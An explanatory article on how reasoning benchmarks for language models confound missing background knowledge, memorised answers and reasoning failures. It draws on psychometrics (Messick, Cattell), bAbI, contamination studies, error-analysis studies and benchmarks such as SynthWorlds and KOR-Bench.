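# Knowledge-light design in reasoning evaluations: separating reasoning failures from missing background knowledge

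## What a reasoning test for a language model measures

Knowledge-light design means building reasoning tests for language models that require as little background knowledge as possible, where background knowledge is any information that a solver needs and the task does not supply. Most hard questions require both facts and the ability to reason from them, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show which was lacking. Test designers who remove the need for these facts, or supply them with the question, hope to attribute the remaining errors to reasoning. Knowledge-intensive benchmarks, by contrast, contain questions that nobody can answer without specialist or factual knowledge, for instance in medicine or law.

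Psychologists had the same difficulty separating poor reasoning from missing knowledge when they tested schoolchildren and immigrants in the first half of the twentieth century, and people who test language models have borrowed much of the psychologists' vocabulary.

### What goes into a score

A language model is a neural network that continues text one short piece at a time. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (billions of numbers, in a large model) to make it better at predicting the next piece. Later rounds train it to follow instructions and solve problems. The finished model can draw on the prompt, which is the text it is given, and on what training has left in the weights, which researchers call parametric knowledge. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that traced factual associations to particular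 layers of the network, and others that changed single facts by editing the weights there.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and distinguished what each is meant to measure from the task and metric used to measure it. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to solve grade-school word problems, and its metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the one in the key. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. About four in five of the benchmarks reviewed used exact match at least in part. This makes scoring easy but leaves out how the model reached its answer.

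A language model usually reaches an answer through a mixture of retrieval and reasoning. Wang and colleagues define retrieval as recalling relevant information with little or no change, and reasoning as deriving information by combining or transforming what is available, through steps such as inference, calculation or comparison. They treat the two as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need both.

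In a made-up test question, a library shelves novels by authors born before 1900 on the ground floor and all other novels upstairs, and the model must say which floor holds a novel by Agatha Christie. The prompt contains the rule but not Christie's birth year, 1890, so the model has to recall the year, compare it with 1900 and apply the rule. If it answers "upstairs", it may have recalled the wrong year, such as 1910, and reasoned correctly from there, or it may have recalled the right year and made a mistake in the comparison. A correct answer is also ambiguous, because a blind guess is right half the time, and a model that recalls 1910 and then gets the comparison wrong also answers "ground floor".

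A knowledge-light version would add Christie's birth year to the prompt, or swap Christie for an invented novelist whose birth year the prompt states. "Upstairs" would then be a reasoning failure, meaning a wrong answer given although the solver had every fact it needed. (Nearly every fact. The solver still has to read English and know what a ground floor is, and background knowledge of this humble sort is hard to remove completely.)

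Multiple-choice questions also let a model reach the right answer by picking the most plausible option without working out the answer first. Wang and colleagues took science questions from the SciQ dataset and replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which became the right choice. Accuracy dropped steeply across the six models they tested, whereas adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference. Some of that drop probably reflects a harder task, since rejecting every option takes more work than spotting one good one. Still, a model that had worked out the answer before looking at the options should have noticed that it was missing.

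Testers can also ask a model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In the same study, this raised the average score on reasoning benchmarks for 14 of 16 models and the average score on knowledge benchmarks for 9, and only the gain in reasoning was statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect, since writing out steps helps a model make a comparison but does much less to supply a birth year it never learned in training. The written steps sometimes show how the model reached its answer, but other researchers have found models giving explanations that do not match how they reached theirs.

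The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. If the harness includes web search, the Christie question no longer tests memory for birth dates, because the model can look up the year. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists the harness as one of five things that jointly determine a score. The others are the system itself, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance, the population the questions come from, and whether the model had prior access to the answers. Leaderboards generally publish only the model's name and the score.

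### Construct validity

A capability such as reasoning is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and the usual evidence for it is correlations between test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics benchmarks to explain that several tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another (convergent validity), and that the pattern of agreement should separate mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity). But two reasoning benchmarks that require the same facts will agree partly because of those facts, so a tester would want to compare both with a plain quiz on the facts before attributing the agreement to reasoning.

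Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) gives the standard account of how tests go wrong. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the ability, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. It may also be too broad, so that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the ability. He called this construct-irrelevant variance, and it can make scores too low or too high. For example, poor readers score too low on a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, while pupils who already know a passage well score too high on a reading test that uses it.

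The classic case is a mathematics test in a language the pupil reads badly. *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students* (Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2010) reports a study of simplifying the wording of mathematics questions. Pupils within each class were randomly assigned the original or the simplified questions. According to Education Week (2010), the simpler wording had its largest effect on pupils who were still learning English, a smaller effect on other pupils with weak language scores, and virtually none on proficient readers. This is good evidence that the original wording tested reading as well as mathematics, because proficient readers should also have gained if the simpler wording had made the mathematics itself easier.

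For a language model, not knowing the birth year in the library question is an irrelevant difficulty, and having seen the question with its answer during training makes it irrelevantly easy. Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Messick called this judgment "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating, for example, might be a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a test of broader mathematical power. Similarly, knowledge of drug interactions distorts a test of pure deduction, but a hospital choosing a model to assist its doctors should not filter it out.

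Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of the benchmark articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. When a test requires world knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, they advise testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the score.

### Culture-fair tests and two kinds of intelligence

The wish to strip knowledge out of a test goes back at least to Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who complained in the 1930s and 1940s that intelligence tests leaned on verbal ability and acquired skills. Cattell built what he called a culture-free test, with seven non-verbal parts and worked examples in place of spoken instructions. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, reproduces the formula in which Cattell and colleagues set out in 1941 what goes into a person's performance *P*:

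*P* = *G* + *dG* + *c* + *t* + *f* + *fv* + *e* + *K*

*G* is inherited general ability, and *dG* is the part of it that environment develops. The term *c* is how close a person's upbringing is to the cultural medium of the test, and *t* is familiarity with tests in general. The remaining terms are passing fluctuations in ability (*f*) and in motivation (*fv*), chance error (*e*) and special talents (*K*). The equation is more a list of components than a model anyone could fit to data, but it defines the aim exactly, which is to reduce *c* and *t* until differences in *P* reflect ability. Both terms have counterparts in a language model, whose training text may resemble a test's material or format to varying degrees. When Cattell's group compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests, the culture-free test ranked second in freedom from culture, behind an existing performance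 test.

In 1943 Cattell divided adult ability into fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability is a general capacity to see relations between things, new or old. Crystallised ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field, which people form using fluid ability but can then apply without fresh insight. Brown's archival research shows that Cattell took much of this distinction from Donald Hebb, who had been testing patients after brain surgery and had already proposed an "intelligence A" and an "intelligence B".

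A puzzle from John Horn, Cattell's former student, shows how a learned procedure and fresh insight can lead to the same answer. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are being worn? Someone who has learned algebra writes *x* for the number of one-legged patients, adds their *x* shoes to the (100 − *x*)/2 pairs worn by the others, and gets 100. A child without algebra may notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, because half wear two and half wear none. The one-legged patients also wear one each, so the answer is again 100. An examiner who sees only the number cannot tell which method produced it.

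Raven's Progressive Matrices, from 1938, became the best-known attempt to measure fluid intelligence. The test-taker sees a pattern of figures with one missing, works out how the figures change across the pattern and picks the one that completes it. Cattell's own test, published in 1949 as the *Culture Free Intelligence Test*, included similar puzzles. Psychologists now call it the Culture Fair test, a more modest name that fits the evidence, because upbringing and schooling turned out to affect scores on both Cattell's puzzles and Raven's. Figures-only tests also have Messick's other problem, since reasoning with abstract shapes is only a part of intelligence. ARC-AGI, a well-known set of grid puzzles, applies much the same idea to AI.

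### The bAbI tasks

What counts as common knowledge depends on who is taking the test, so a tester can't take the same things for granted with a machine as with a person. Examiners of people skip what everyone knows, since there is no point in asking about it. Davis (2018), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, objected that a computer may lack exactly this knowledge, such as the fact that a watermelon does not fit into a sandwich bag. He found that eight of the 75 questions in a sample SAT physics paper drew on knowledge of the everyday world, most of them only slightly. Today's models have absorbed far more of this knowledge than the systems of 2018, but his point still applies to test design.

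One way around this is to test models on a world so small that the tester controls everything in it. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), from Facebook, introduced 20 toy tasks of this kind, known as bAbI. A simulation like an old text adventure moves a few characters between rooms, where they pick things up and put them down. The program turns these events into short sentences and computes the right answers from its record of where everything is. A typical task involves four characters, six places and three objects, and the whole vocabulary is about 150 words. In one of the easier tasks, the model reads that John is in the playground and that he picked up the football, and has to say where the football is. Other tasks cover counting, negation, simple deduction and finding a path between rooms.

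Weston and colleagues said they wanted success or failure on a task to give unequivocal feedback about a system's abilities. They thought school science exams were unsuitable because each question mixes so many sub-tasks that nobody can tell which one a system failed. They called their own tasks self-contained, but in a different sense from current usage. Each task came with 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, and the training questions were supposed to supply whatever common sense the test required, such as that hungry people go to the kitchen. They also released a version with the English words shuffled so that no human could read it. A system that learned only from the training questions should do about as well on this version as on the original, while one that relied on outside knowledge of English would probably do worse.

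Weston and colleagues set a pass mark of 95%, which they admitted was arbitrary. A standard neural network of the time (an LSTM) passed none of the 20 tasks. Their best system, an extended "memory network" that also learned during training which sentences mattered for each answer, passed 16. It failed at counting, listing objects, judging relative positions (65%) and finding paths (36%). Separate scores for each task are far more useful to an engineer than one overall percentage. Weston and colleagues claimed only that a system that fails one of the tasks will probably fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. They cautioned that a system that passes them all may still be a long way from full reasoning.

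### Contamination and legitimate knowledge

The bAbI tasks have been freely available online since 2015, so the training data of a language model trained on web text may well include them. Contamination is the presence of test items, or very similar items, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes: the training data includes the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions; later training uses sets of similar questions and answers; and occasionally developers add test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard scores. Inexact copies can also raise scores. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model, trained on reworded test items, reached the scores of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

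All of a model's knowledge comes from prior exposure, so exposure alone can't count as contamination. Angulo and colleagues compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key. They count prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without using the claimed capability. In the library question, a model that learned Christie's birth year from a biography has legitimate background knowledge, because it still has to infer the answer from that year. If the model had seen the riddle with its solution, it would already have the answer and wouldn't need to make the inference.

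Whether recalling a fact counts as success depends on what the test is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues describe a question that asks a model to predict, from older evidence, which gene causes a disease, when the model's training data extends past the date of the gene's discovery. Remembering the discovery is what a genetics quiz is meant to test, but in a test of scientific inference it replaces the inference, even if the question itself has never appeared anywhere before.

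Benchmark makers commonly publish one set of questions and keep another private, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a defence against contamination. This keeps the private questions out of training data. But scores can still depend on whether the model has the background knowledge a question requires, such as a fact about a gene, or has practised on thousands of near-identical problems with different numbers. A private set also doesn't protect a test whose harness lets the model find the answers while the test is running.

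## How missing or memorised facts distort a reasoning score

The argument for knowledge-light design has four premises:

1. Answering a hard question takes both facts and inference.
2. A single score cannot show which of the two a model lacked.
3. If a task supplies its facts, or needs none, missing facts cannot cause an error.
4. The errors that remain are therefore reasoning failures.

The fourth premise assumes that nothing besides facts and reasoning can go wrong, though it looks like a conclusion. In practice, a model can also misread a diagram or give its answer in a format that the scoring software does not recognise. The other premises are open to challenge too. A model that remembers the answer does not need to infer it. A breakdown of individual errors may recover some of the information lost in a single score. A task that seems to supply all the facts it requires usually leaves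 a few unstated.

The easiest claim to defend is that a single score hides the cause of failure. Wang and colleagues also start from this claim, arguing that accuracy alone does not separate memorised knowledge from reasoning.

### Two facts and two steps

Suppose the library that shelves novels by their authors' birth years receives two novels, one by Agatha Christie and one by George Orwell (born in 1903), and a model has to say which floor each belongs on. The prompt leaves out both birth years, so the model needs two facts and two comparisons with 1900. Let *k* be the chance that it knows any one fact, and *r* the chance that it gets any one step right. If these chances are independent and the model never gets the answer by luck, it answers correctly with probability

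*k* × *k* × *r* × *r* = *k*²*r*²

Model A has the better memory (*k* = 0.9, *r* = 0.8) and Model B is the better reasoner (*k* = 0.8, *r* = 0.9), but both score 52%. When the tester adds the birth years to the prompt, *k* becomes 1 for both models and the score becomes *r*², so A scores 64% and B scores 81%.

The tie also hides the different causes of the errors. Out of 100 questions, A and B each get 48 wrong. A lacks at least one fact in about 19 of these, and in the other 29 it has both facts but reasons incorrectly. B lacks at least one fact in 36 of its wrong answers, so only 12 are reasoning failures.

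Neither assumption holds for real models. On a test with four options, a model that guesses whenever it gets stuck will get a quarter of those guesses right. Guessing lifts both models to 64% on the original test, so they still tie, but B's lead with the facts supplied shrinks from 17 points to 13. Dependence between facts breaks the tie. A model that knows Christie's birth year is more likely to know Orwell's, and if the two facts always came together, *k*² would become *k*. A would then score 58% on the original test and B 65%. A single value of *k* also can't describe a real model, which will almost always know the birth years of famous authors and rarely know those of obscure ones. The formula shows that equal scores can come from opposite weaknesses, but it can't be used to work out a model's knowledge and reasoning from its score, both because of these simplifications and because one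 equation can't determine two unknowns.

### Remembered answers

So far A and B have had to work out every answer. When a model remembers the answer from training, it can respond from knowledge alone, so the question no longer requires inference as well.

Suppose A recalls the answers to 30% of the questions outright and works out the rest as before. Its score becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.518 = 0.66

| | Model A | Model B |
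|---|---|---|
| Chance of knowing each fact (*k*) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of getting each step right (*r*) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Score on the original test | 52% | 52% |
| Score with the facts supplied | 64% | 81% |
| Score on the original test if A recalls 30% of answers | 66% | 52% |

A now looks 14 points better than B, although B is the better reasoner. Missing facts lower a reasoning score, and remembered answers raise it. These effects happen to almost cancel for A, whose 66% is close to its score with the facts supplied, but B's score is still 29 points too low.

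Adding the birth years to the prompt does not fully fix this. If the tester leaves the question otherwise unchanged, A can still recall 30% of the answers and scores 75%, although its reasoning alone would earn 64%. If it could recall 47% of the answers, it would match B's score. The tester therefore also has to change the question enough that the memorised answer is no longer correct.

It is easier to measure how often models could have memorised test items than how often they did. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes multiple-choice questions much as the first premise does: the test-taker has to understand the question, recall related facts and deduce the answer from them. Its software searches the web for each question and its answer, and a language model judges whether the results contain the item. Pages that contain only the underlying fact do not count.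 One of the 12 benchmarks it checked was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. The software found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. That figure is more likely too low than too high, because in trials the software's main fault was missing items that human searchers had found.

Balepur and colleagues also found that models tend to score higher on the questions that are online. Memorisation could explain this, but questions that circulate widely may also be easier. The 30% in the example is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model.

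### How much of the well-known benchmarks is recall

Several of the most widely cited benchmarks mix recall and reasoning in unknown proportions. MMLU has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to medical genetics. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry meant to be hard to answer with a quick web search, and Humanity's Last Exam collects questions from specialists about the most advanced parts of their fields. MedQA uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

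Two medical questions show how the need for recall and inference can vary. The first requires only recalling that selenium is the element that causes "blind staggers" in livestock. In the second, a mechanic becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, his pupils are contracted, and the test-taker has to choose a treatment. The farm setting and the symptoms suggest pesticide poisoning, which is treated with atropine and pralidoxime. Choosing that treatment takes inference, but the inference is impossible without knowing what the poison does to the body and which drugs counteract it.

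Chain-of-thought prompting gave an early clue to the mixture in MMLU. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) had 14 models answer the questions twice, once immediately and once after writing out their steps. They then grouped the questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, a crude but effective indicator of calculation. About a tenth of MMLU questions and about two-fifths of MMLU-Pro questions met this test.

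Writing out steps added 4.2 points to GPT-4o's score on MMLU, and 58% of that gain came from questions with an equals sign. On MMLU-Pro it added 17.7 points, 97% of them from such questions. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by about 39 points on questions with an equals sign and by about one point on the rest. The equals-sign share of the gain on MMLU varied between models, from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B. The paper's headline figure of "as much as 95%" is near the top of this range. Subject names were a poor guide to where written steps would help. Business was among the MMLU-Pro subjects that gained most, because many business questions are calculations about money.

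The experiment supports the claim that most MMLU questions involve no long calculation, but not that nine-tenths of MMLU is recall. Sprague and colleagues also found little or no gain from written steps on commonsense questions and on reading comprehension from the American law-school admission test, both of which involve reasoning. Some inferences are apparently short enough for a model to make without writing anything down. Sprague and colleagues point out that memorised answers also shrink the gain, because a model that has memorised an answer does just as well without the steps. The experiment is also dated, since current leading models commonly reason at length before they answer.

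Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to predict whether a question mainly tests knowledge or reasoning, using expert labels from a benchmark called MedXpertQA. They applied this classifier to 12,609 questions from 11 biomedical benchmarks and found that only about a third were reasoning-heavy.

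| Questions | Number | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (biology and health) | 390 | 96% | 4% |
| MMLU-Pro (biology and health) | 1,535 | 88% | 12% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and medicine) | 147 | 78% | 22% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 35% | 65% |
| All 11 benchmarks | 12,609 | 67% | 33% |

The GPQA figure is startling because developers often cite GPQA as evidence of scientific reasoning, but it deserves some suspicion. On 100 held-out questions, half of each type, the classifier agreed with the original labels 81% of the time. A medical expert who labelled the same questions agreed with them 79% of the time, so the classifier is about as good as a human judge, but human judges disagree on about one question in five. Another classifier that used only the number of words reached 72%. Long patient histories tend to be labelled as reasoning, and a short molecular biology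 question may be labelled as knowledge however many steps it takes.

Some of the classifier's mistakes fit this suspicion. One question gives a diabetic woman's medical history, vital signs and laboratory results, and the correct answer is the standard screening test for kidney disease. That answer is the same for practically any diabetic patient, and the expert labelled the question as knowledge, but the classifier labelled it as reasoning. The classifier made the opposite mistake on a two-sentence question about a boy with bleeding joints whose uncles on both sides have the same complaint. It labelled the question as knowledge, but the expert thought the test-taker had to reason from the family history.

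Thapa and colleagues found that all five general-purpose models they tested did worse on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones, which they interpreted as a weakness in reasoning. Most of the gap seems to come from one very hard benchmark, MedXpertQA, which supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions and 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. Even OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 44% on it. Across all the benchmarks, o4-mini scored 77% on knowledge-heavy questions and 69% on reasoning-heavy ones, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% and 64%. Reweighting the published scores so that both groups contain the same mix of benchmarks shrinks the gap from 8 points to 0.3 for o4-mini and from 11 points to 0.7 for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are rough because a few of the subgroups are tiny.

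In the same study, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 8.5 points on knowledge-heavy questions but by only 4.7 points on reasoning-heavy ones. One would expect the opposite if written steps help mainly with reasoning, as Wang and colleagues and Sprague and colleagues found. Writing about a topic may help a model recall facts about it, or many of the knowledge-heavy questions may need more inference than their label suggests.

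### Diagnosing errors one by one

Another approach is to examine the wrong answers and decide what caused each. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this in *MMMU*, a benchmark of 11,550 college-level questions, nearly all with pictures such as charts, medical scans or chemical structures. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used model that could interpret images, scored 55.7%. Expert annotators examined a random sample of 150 of its errors and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. The rest were mostly misread text, refusals and faults in the answer key.

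These percentages depend on a rule for classifying errors with more than one cause. In one case, GPT-4V detected the double circles in a computer-science diagram but lacked the knowledge that they mark an "accept state", where the machine approves its input. Yue and colleagues counted this kind of error as missing knowledge, although it first appears as a misreading of the picture. They counted an error as a reasoning error only when the model had interpreted the question correctly and recalled the necessary knowledge.

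In the library example, model A both lacks a fact and gets a reasoning step wrong in about 7 of its 48 errors. Reasoning accounts for 61% of A's errors if the annotators' rule counts these as knowledge errors, and 75% if it counts them as reasoning errors.

Studies that tested GPT-4V on other questions found different proportions. *CMMMU* (2024), a Chinese-language counterpart of MMMU, attributed 26% of errors to perception, 26% to reasoning and 22% to missing knowledge. Its reasoning category included cases where the model reasoned from something it had misperceived, which Yue and colleagues would have put elsewhere. *MMT-Bench* (2024), which covers a wide range of visual tasks, attributed 51% to perception and only 10% to reasoning. These results don't contradict one another, because GPT-4V's reasoning error rate depends on the questions and the rules for classifying errors, and both differed.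 Automating the classification doesn't remove the uncertainty, since the best model tested in *MMErroR* (2026) named the right type of error only 67% of the time.

*MMMU-Pro* (2024), a later and harder version of MMMU, attributed a larger share of errors to reasoning, at 46% of 60 errors by GPT-4o. Harder questions change the mix of errors, and better knowledge alone can raise the share due to reasoning, so the larger share doesn't show that the newer model reasons worse. Suppose *k* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in the library example while *r* stays at 0.8. Reasoning failures then go from 39% of all errors to 61%, though the model reasons equally well in both cases. Their number also rises, because the model has the facts for more questions and so has more chances to make a reasoning error.

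A breakdown of errors also leaves out correct answers that a model reached without the abilities the test is meant to measure. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the MMMU questions without the pictures, and the models still averaged 51.2%. Yuan and colleagues attribute such results to wording that gives answers away and to facts the models already know. They then filtered MMMU and 17 other benchmarks, removing faulty questions, questions that nearly every model got right, and questions that models could often answer without the picture. Only 15.7% of MMMU's questions remained. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.2% on the remaining questions from MMMU and MMMU-Pro. It scored lowest in visual logic, at 40.4%, out of the seven categories in the filtered set.

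### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A developer who sees a score of 52% could try to raise it by adding retrieval or by training the model further in reasoning. Retrieval software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Perfect retrieval would raise *k* to 1, which would take B, the better reasoner, from 52% to 81% but A only to 64%. Perfect reasoning would take A to 81% and B only to 64%. A developer who chose the wrong remedy would therefore end up 17 points lower than with the right one.

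Thapa and colleagues think missing knowledge is the more manageable problem in medicine, because a model can look up a drug or a disease but can't look up how to weigh one patient's confusing symptoms. That seems right, though a model also has to recognise that it needs to look something up.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) describes a case in which more training in reasoning did not help. The researchers compared the base version of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, mostly about mathematics and code. After the same medical training, the base model averaged 53% on five medical tests and the reasoning-trained one 38%. The reasoning-trained model also made statements of fact that agreed with medical references less often (56% of steps, against 63%). The researchers suspect that its earlier training in mathematics and code conflicted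 with the medical material. In four of the five tests, accuracy was more closely related to whether the facts in the steps were correct than to how far each step advanced the answer. These results all come from variants of one small model, and larger models may well behave differently.

The choice of remedy doesn't always matter much. Thapa and colleagues used reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) to further train a version of Llama 3.1 8B that already had medical training on 7,627 difficult questions. In one run the questions were reasoning-heavy, and in another they were knowledge-heavy. The model's score on reasoning-heavy test questions rose from 47.1% to 49.0% in the reasoning run and to 48.7% in the knowledge run, which is practically the same. This is not very surprising, since most medical questions draw on both reasoning and knowledge.

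Wrong forecasts may do more harm than wrong remedies, because more people rely on them. In the earlier example, the model's *k* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while *r* stays at 0.8. Its score on the original test rises from 41% to 52%, so anyone who treats the test as a measure of reasoning will see rapid progress and may expect it to continue. With the facts supplied, the old and new versions both score 64%. A company that wants a model to reason about its internal documents, which no model has seen in training, would gain nothing from the upgrade.

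Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of AI testing, point out that benchmark scores appear in regulatory filings as well as press releases. They treat a score as the sum of three things:

score = true quality + systematic bias + noise ÷ validity

Here validity means how well the benchmark's questions distinguish current models, and noise matters less as validity rises. Contamination is part of the bias. A tester can reduce noise by adding more questions of the same kind, but if a model remembers 30% of those as well, the bias doesn't change. Esposito and Zhang warn that contamination makes progress on a benchmark look faster than progress in the underlying skill.

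Missing facts make forecasts of a model's abilities too low. A regulator who sees Model B's score of 52% might conclude that it cannot yet do some kind of risky work, when half or more of the shortfall comes from missing facts that anyone could supply. Once a user connects B to a good search engine, its score could rise to as much as 81% without further training.

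## What counts as background knowledge

According to the third premise, missing facts cannot cause an error if a task supplies its facts or needs none. Whether any task meets that condition depends on what counts as a fact. Even when the library question gives the novelist's birth year as 1890, the solver has to know that 1890 comes before 1900, that an author has only one birth year, and that the ground floor is not upstairs.

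### Six kinds of knowledge

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts about named things | Agatha Christie's birth year is 1890 |
| General knowledge of a field | Atropine counteracts some kinds of pesticide poisoning |
| Common sense | A warm room gets colder if someone opens the window in winter |
| Language | "Blacktop" means asphalt |
| Conventions | In "knights and knaves" puzzles, knights always tell the truth |
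| Procedures | How to do long multiplication, or how to work through cases |

A test can exclude all facts about named things and still depend on most other kinds of background knowledge. In a typical knights-and-knaves puzzle, two islanders, Ann and Bob, are each either a knight or a knave. Ann says that both of them are knaves, and the solver must work out what each one is. A newcomer might take "knight" to mean a man in armour, but the tester can prevent this by stating that knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

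The solver then needs a procedure, which is to assume something in order to refute it. If Ann were a knight, her statement would be true, which would make her a knave, so she cannot be a knight. Her statement is therefore false, which means that at least one of them is a knight, and that has to be Bob. The procedure isn't given in the puzzle, so someone who had never come across it might be stuck despite having every fact.

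Background knowledge includes language and conventions, which test-writers use without noticing. Davis discusses a New York science question for nine-year-olds about the best surface for a roller-skating race, where the right answer was "blacktop". He had never heard the word as a child, because people where he grew up called it asphalt. He also discusses a physics question in which a magnetic field might point "out of the page". Students learn to read this as a direction in three-dimensional space, but a computer that receives the exam as a file has no physical page to use as a reference.

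Common sense has the vaguest boundary. *Commonsense Knowledge in Wikidata* (2020) gives it three characteristics: it is about concepts rather than named things, most people share it, and it does not belong to a specialist field. A fact can have some of these characteristics but not others. Nearly everyone knows that Paris is in France, but that is a fact about named things. The fact that selenium causes "blind staggers" in livestock is about concepts, but few people outside veterinary medicine know it. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) reports Davis's complaint that many tests of common sense contain a good deal of encyclopedic and expert knowledge.

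### Where SynthWorlds and KOR-Bench draw the line

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) defines factual knowledge as knowledge tied to a named entity, such as the dates of Barack Obama's presidency. Domain-general knowledge is everything else, including arithmetic, physical laws and the concept of a university.

SynthWorlds takes connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and produces two sets of documents whose sentences are the same except that one set uses real names and the other uses invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto has to become the University of Metrovale. The knowledge advantage gap is a model's score on tasks with the real names minus its score on the same tasks with the invented ones.

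By this definition the selenium fact is domain-general, because it contains no proper name and renaming would leave it unchanged. This barely affects the comparison between the two versions of a task, since both require the same general knowledge. It would matter if someone treated the score on the invented-name version alone as a measure of pure reasoning. Gu and colleagues deliberately keep common sense (hospitals have doctors) and logical relations (a parent's parent is a grandparent) in their documents.

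Ma, Du and colleagues (2024), in *KOR-Bench*, start from the rules of a task instead of its names. They call a task knowledge-orthogonal if solving it depends on rules stated in the prompt, with background knowledge playing at most a minor part. Let *R* be the rules and *K* the background knowledge, from which they explicitly exclude common sense. *P* is the strength of belief that an answer is right, and the knowledge impact factor *β* is the proportional change in *P* when background knowledge joins the rules:

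*β* = [*P*(with *R* and *K*) − *P*(with *R* alone)] ÷ *P*(with *R* alone)

If *P* is 0.80 with the rules alone and 0.82 with background knowledge added, *β* is 0.025, which is small enough to qualify. Background knowledge can also lower *P*, for instance when a rule gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. If *P* drops to 0.60, *β* is −0.25. Ma and colleagues allow *β* to fall almost to −1, which is hard to reconcile with their further condition that *P* should be about the same with and without *K*.

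The bigger problem is that nobody can measure *P* with *R* alone, because a model that had learned nothing in training could not read the rules. The formula is best taken as a description of the designers' goal.

The benchmark itself has 125 rules in five categories, and the 25 rules for made-up mathematical operations show how much knowledge can remain. One of them is

*a* ¢ *b* = log*_b_* *a* + log*_a_* *b*

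so 8 ¢ 2 is 3 + 1/3. The symbol ¢ is new and the prompt defines it, but the solver has to know what a logarithm is. Another rule defines *a* ★ *b* as the integral of 2*x* from *a* to *b*, which makes 1 ★ 3 equal to 8 for anyone who has studied calculus and means nothing to anyone else. By Ma and colleagues' own classification, 17 of the 25 rules go beyond arithmetic, powers and roots. They acknowledge that a model must already know classical mathematical operations.

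| Kind of knowledge | SynthWorlds (invented names) | KOR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about named things | Removed by renaming | Mostly unnecessary, though one category uses the settings of existing films, series and games |
| General knowledge of a field | Left in | Partly replaced by new rules; logarithms, calculus and matrices remain |
| Common sense | Left in | Left in |
| Language | Left in | Left in |
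| Conventions | Left in | Largely stated in the rules |
| Procedures | Left in | Partly stated, as in the steps of a cipher; general methods such as elimination remain |

### Times tables

It can be hard to tell knowledge from reasoning in arithmetic. Most adults recall that 7 × 8 is 56, although they could also work it out by adding eights. Most have to calculate 47 × 68, usually by adding 47 × 8 = 376 and 47 × 60 = 2,820 to get 3,196, and they use the times tables to find both products. A solver who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 and does everything else correctly gets 3,194. This is a knowledge error if the tester counts the times tables as facts, but a reasoning failure if the tester counts them as part of the skill of calculating.

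*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) splits the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, into components and ranks them by curvature. A component's curvature is roughly how much the model's errors grow, averaged over many texts, when the weights shift slightly in that component's direction. Average curvature is high for components that the model uses for many texts, and low for those it needs only to recite a few particular passages, because shifting the weights in those directions makes no difference to most texts.

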